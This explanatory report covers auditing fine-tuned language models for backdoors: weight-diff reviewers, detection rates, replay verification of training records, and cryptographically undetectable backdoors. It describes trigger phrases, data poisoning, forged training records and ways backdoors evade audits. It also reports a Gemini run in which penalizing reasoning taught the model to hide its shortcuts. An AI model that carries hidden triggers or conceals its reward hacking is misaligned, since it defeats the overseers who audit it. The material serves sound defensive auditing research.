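In a real audit, whoever makes the final judgement doesn't know the target word. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tested this by giving OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a one-page summary of the weight change, six example tasks, and a brief stating what the fine-tune was supposed to do.

The models were versions of Gemma 3 270M that write code for web requests. In the main backdoor, a secret phrase makes the code contact an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test". A script wrote the summary without running any text through the models. One of its two tables lists tokens that match the strongest output directions. For the other, the script ran single-token vectors through the last MLP from before and after fine-tuning, and listed the tokens whose scores rose most. In one backdoored model, the vector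 for "test" raised the score of "invalid", which happened in none of the 22 clean fine-tunes used for comparison.

The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged seven of 320 clean models, a false positive rate of 2.2%. When the revealing rows were removed from the summary, it flagged none of the 47, so its judgement depended on those rows. When the brief allowed the new address, it flagged only one. The detection rate fell with the share of poisoned data, from 15 of 16 models at 22% to 11 of 16 at 4%.

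Bulut also trained 640 harmless models on answers that contained ".invalid" just as often, but only when the task asked for it. The reviewer flagged five of them. Their summaries rarely mentioned ".invalid", probably because the starting model already used such addresses on request and had nothing new to learn. Unlike the trigger searches, the summaries mostly omitted words that the model had merely seen in training.

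The method worked much less well on other changes. It caught none of the 12 models that altered one character of the address, and two of 16 with harmful changes that another language model had proposed. It also missed all 48 backdoored LoRA models, because fine-tuning had changed only their attention blocks and the table based on the last MLP was therefore empty. This is a weakness of the summary rather than of weight comparison in general, since Petrowitsch and colleagues obtained readable words from a LoRA run that changed more of the model.

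For comparison, Bulut ran the starting and final models on the six example tasks, without the trigger, and gave the same reviewer a list of the tokens that had become more likely. This took twelve passes through the models. The reviewer flagged 46 of the 47 fully fine-tuned backdoored models and 41 of the 48 LoRA ones, with one false alarm among 160 of the separately trained clean models. Of the 47, it caught seven only from the outputs and one only from the weights. The difference between the two methods could be due to chance on these models, but not on the LoRA models.

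## Combining the checks into an audit

An auditor with two imperfect checks can flag a model when either one fires or only when both do. In Bulut's experiment, flagging a model when either check fired would have caught all 47 of the fully fine-tuned backdoored models, because the weight check caught the one model that the output check missed. But every extra check adds false alarms, which matter most when nearly all the models are harmless.

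### When harmful jobs are rare

Suppose a company runs 10,000 fine-tuning jobs for its customers and 10 of them are harmful. It audits each job with the agent that Egler and colleagues gave access to the data and both models, which detected 56.2% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. The company can expect these alarms:

- harmful jobs: 10 × 0.562 = 5.6
- harmless jobs: 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9

About one alarm in 19 is real. Lowering the agent's threshold hardly helps. At a 5% false positive rate, the agent detected 60.1% of harmful jobs, so the company would catch 0.4 more on average and raise about 400 more false alarms. At the original threshold, more than a third of the alarms would be real if there were 100 harmful jobs instead of 10.

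The effect of a second check is easiest to calculate with odds. Before any check, the odds that a job is harmful are 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. An alarm multiplies the odds by the detection rate divided by the false positive rate, here 56.2, raising them to about 1 to 18. If a second check has the same rates and its errors are unrelated to the first one's, a second alarm multiplies the odds by 56.2 again, to about 3 to 1.

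Shared errors weaken this effect. Suppose 30% of the false alarms have a cause that both checks respond to. The second check then repeats all of those and 1% of the rest, or 30.7% in total. The multiplier falls from 56.2 to 1.8 (0.562/0.307).

| When the company flags a job | Harmful jobs flagged, out of 10 | Harmless jobs flagged | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check fires | 5.6 | 99.9 | 1 in 19 |
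| Both checks fire, unrelated errors | 3.2 | 1.0 | 3 in 4 |
| Both checks fire, 30% of false alarms shared | 3.2 | 30.7 | 1 in 11 |
| Either check fires, unrelated errors | 8.1 | 198.8 | 1 in 26 |

The 30% is illustrative, but shared errors are a real problem. Some of the harmless jobs that Egler and colleagues' agent flagged had weakened the model's safeguards. A second agent, a tailored benchmark and a human tester would probably all get harmful answers from those models too. The weight comparisons share a different error, since the matched controls showed that they can pick up words a model merely saw in training. A second check is therefore most useful if it relies on a different kind of evidence.

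### Why the loss and reward settings belong in the record

The data and weights do not always show what a run rewarded. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model learned to mention its shortcuts less, which does not mean it took fewer.

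Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, from 100 to 126 for example, the number of unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to about 46.

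An auditor who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving, and checking the training prompts would not have corrected the mistake. In a comparable run where the penalty was not based on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that penalizing the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning them.

For each part of the reward, the record should include its code or grading instructions, its weight in the total, and the exact text it receives. It should also include a sample of the model's responses with their scores, because a settings file shows only what the trainer intended.

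Supervised and preference training need the same care. If a configuration error swaps the preferred and rejected columns in DPO, the model is trained to favor the responses it should avoid. The record should also include the learning rate because it can affect how misaligned a model becomes, as Schreiber and Goldstein found with GPT-4o.

### A developer auditing its own run

A developer can save everything, so it should decide what to keep before the run starts:

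- the full training mixture in the order used, with the source of each row
- the system prompts, loss and reward settings, and learning rates
- for reinforcement learning, the sampled responses and their scores
- the starting and final weights, and checkpoints with the optimiser's state
- the same material from earlier training stages, since a behaviour may have begun there

Researchers have mostly tested the checks one at a time, so the best order for them is partly a matter of judgement. A reasonable one is:

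1. **Before training**, test the starting model, because every later comparison measures only change. Have a language model read all the rows, and look for names, templates or system prompts that occur in only one source.
2. **During training**, run a cheap activation monitor on each checkpoint if one has been calibrated for this model and training method. Otherwise, run a short behavioural test. An alarm calls for the full behavioural test on that checkpoint and the previous one.
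3. **After training**, compare the starting and final models on ordinary text and decode the weight difference, even if there was no alarm. If a word appears that the purpose of the run doesn't explain, search the data for it and put it into prompts for both models.
4. **If a bad answer appears**, use it to rank the training rows. Remove the top rows, retrain, and compare the result with several random removals.

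The behaviour is confirmed when the final model shows it reliably under a stated condition and the starting model does not. To confirm the cause, the developer should also add the removed rows to unrelated data and see whether the behaviour returns. If removing the rows has no effect, the model is still bad, but the developer should look for the cause in earlier training stages.

### A company that fine-tunes models for customers

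A fine-tuning service also runs the training, so it can save the same record. But it has far less time for each job, and some of its customers may be trying to deceive it. It should keep at least the uploaded data, any system prompts, the settings, the weights from before and after fine-tuning and, for LoRA runs, a few checkpoints.

An auditing agent with access to the data and both models is a good first check on every job. It should report the exact prompts and conditions behind its score so someone else can repeat the test. For each flagged job, a second tester then sends several harmful requests to both models, with and without the condition the agent found in the data.

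| Result of the repeat test | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Only the final model gives harmful answers, and only under the condition | A backdoor, private code or special instruction | Block release and find the rows that teach the condition |
| Only the final model gives harmful answers, with or without the condition | Broad misalignment, or safeguards weakened by accident | Withhold the model and train a matched control |
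| Both models give harmful answers | A weakness in the starting model | Fix the starting model, and do not count this against the customer |
| Neither model gives harmful answers | Chance or an error by the agent | Try new prompts before clearing the job |

A repeatable difference under a known condition is enough to confirm that a model is unsafe to release, but it does not prove that the customer intended harm. The matched control helps auditors judge intent. If training on harmless answers to the same prompts weakens the safeguards just as much, the damage was more likely accidental.

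Repeating tests on flagged jobs can't recover the four or so harmful jobs that the agent missed. Random sampling is unlikely to find them either, since a sample of 500 unflagged jobs would contain one only about a fifth of the time. A better option is to run a different kind of check on every job, such as comparing both models on unrelated web text. This can reveal a trait learned from number sequences, even though the trait isn't visible in the data. However, it also produces more false alarms, as the last row of the earlier table shows.

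### An outsider with two sets of weights

An outside auditor should start by saving exact copies of the starting and fine-tuned models, including their tokenisers and chat templates, and checking that the starting model is the right one. If the run used LoRA, the difference between the two models in each trained matrix should have a low rank. A large, high-rank difference may mean that the run used full fine-tuning or started from another version of the model.

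The outsider next runs Diff Mining on several kinds of text and decodes the weight difference, since neither method needs the trigger. The outsider can also make a rough control by fine-tuning the starting model on harmless data that fits the model's stated purpose, then repeating both comparisons. Words that rank just as high in the control are poor leads. The outsider then puts the remaining words and phrases into ordinary prompts and compares the two models' answers.

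A phrase that reliably triggers bad behaviour in the final model, but not in the starting one, confirms a backdoor. A high rank on a list of candidate phrases isn't enough to confirm one, and even a confirmed backdoor doesn't show whether anyone intended it.

If the audit finds nothing, the outsider should report which texts and candidate triggers it covered and avoid calling the model clean, since diluted training data may have hidden the trace. When the stakes are high, this result is a reason to ask for the training record.

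### Checking that the record is genuine

Someone who hides a backdoor can also hand over a false record of the training run, such as the dataset without its poisoned rows. The most direct way to test the record is to repeat the run using that record and check whether it produces the same weights. This takes too much compute for most pretraining runs, but many fine-tuning runs last only a few hundred updates.

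Repeating a run exactly requires more than the data and weights. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) also restores the optimiser's running averages, the state of the random number generator, the learning-rate schedule and the position in the dataset. It uses deterministic GPU operations on matching hardware and software, because ordinary operations can give slightly different results each time. With these precautions, it reproduced all 2,100 tested steps bit for bit, on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Recording runs this way made training a 7-billion-weight model 13% to 50% slower.

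For longer runs, ReplayAudit checks only some of the steps:

1. The client and the training provider agree on the data and settings before training.
2. At each step, the provider records a hash of the model's state, the batch and the reported loss. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the original changes.
3. The provider saves a complete checkpoint every few steps.
4. After training, the provider seals the list of hashes. Only then does the auditor choose steps at random.
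5. The auditor restores the checkpoint before each chosen step, repeats the training up to that step, and compares the results with the record.

If k of the N steps are false and the auditor chooses s of them, the chance of choosing at least one false step is

P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 200 steps and ten checks, the chance is 5% for one false step, 23% for five and 41% for ten. Replaying from a checkpoint also covers the steps in between, so the chance of catching a false step can be higher.

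Random replay should, by the formula, be good at exposing undeclared poison spread through a run. If 1% of the rows are secretly poisoned and each batch has 32 rows, about 28% of batches contain at least one poisoned row. In a run of 200 steps that is about 55 false steps, and an auditor who replays ten steps at random has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If the attacker confines the poison to a single batch, the chance drops to 5%, and the auditor would need to replay 180 steps to raise it to 90%.

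In a test on a model with seven billion weights, Xia and colleagues planted two false reports and a skipped update in a run of 100 steps. The random audit accepted seven of its ten chosen steps, then rejected one whose reported update size was zero when the real size was 0.085. The audit took 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training.

The researchers also tried concentrating the checks on steps with unusual reported losses or update sizes. This cut the audit time for altered learning rates by 49% and 67% in two settings, but the audit took 38% longer for skipped updates that did not look unusual. They had set the number of checks using the known positions of the alterations, which a real auditor would not know. Random sampling is safer when the attack is unknown.

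Exact replay isn't always possible. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed a cheaper test based on the fact that a model temporarily memorises what it has just seen. They measure this for a row as

memorisation = average loss on held-out rows − loss on the row

In GPT-2 experiments, the average for a group of rows peaked at the checkpoint right after the model trained on them. If the claimed data has no such peak, the model probably did not train on it at that point. Testing 1% of the rows takes about 1.3% as much computing as the original run.

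This test can reveal that claimed rows were missing from training, but it can't detect secret rows, because the auditor has no copy of them to test. Retraining part of the run can expose additions if the auditor picks the right part. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small additions and so can't yet detect inserted backdoors.

A trainer might also look for a second, innocent dataset that appears to produce the same weights. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) notes that two valid records would imply that a model both did and did not train on certain examples. Choi and colleagues prevent this by calculating the random seed from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing a single row then changes the order of all the data, and the altered record no longer matches the checkpoints. The protocol does not cover reinforcement learning, as *Open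 Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) also points out, because the training data does not exist before the run.

Zero-knowledge proofs could let a provider prove how it trained a model without revealing the data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 to 31.2 seconds of proving time per LoRA step, so proving a run of 225 updates would take one to two hours. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes research on such proofs as beginning to produce definitions and prototypes.

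Verification shows only that the declared data and settings produced the weights. ReplayAudit explicitly excludes from its scope harmful data that the provider has declared. A verified run on the sleeper agent's 2,400 rows would still produce a sleeper agent, so the auditor has to read the data as well.

### Backdoors designed to be undetectable

Some backdoors can escape every practical test of the finished model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for classifiers in two situations, both under standard cryptographic assumptions.

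In one backdoor construction, the auditor can query the model but can't look inside it. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. When small details of an input form a valid signature, the classifier changes its answer. If the signature scheme is secure, no efficient auditor can find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ by querying both, because that would be about as hard as forging a signature. The attacker can add such a backdoor to any classifier, but the guarantee doesn't cover an auditor who reads the weights.

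In the other result, the auditor has the complete model and its training data. The attacker follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The numbers look random to anyone without the attacker's key, but they contain a hidden pattern that lets the attacker change the model's answers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one, even if the attacker reveals the random numbers. The proof assumes that it is hard to solve either certain lattice problems or the problem of finding a hidden cluster in a random network.

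This stronger result covers only two simple kinds of model, those based on random Fourier features and neural networks with a single hidden layer. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether it extends to other popular training methods, so it does not prove that a fine-tuned language model can hide a backdoor from someone who has its weights. It also does not apply to backdoors made by poisoning data, which the researchers expect existing detection methods to expose.

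A verified run would rule out a signature check that someone added to the weights after training, because honest training on the declared data would not have produced it. Tampered random numbers are harder to rule out, because every replayed step will match if they are part of the recorded starting state. The auditor therefore has to supply the random numbers, require proof that the trainer drew them properly, or generate them jointly with parties who are not all dishonest. Choi and colleagues' seed rule should also help, since a trainer who must derive the starting weights from a hash can't simply choose weights with a hidden pattern.

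These remedies work best when the client chooses the data and method and the provider only supplies the computing power. Goldwasser and colleagues consider the problem much harder when the client also relies on the provider's expertise, because then there may be no agreed procedure to verify.
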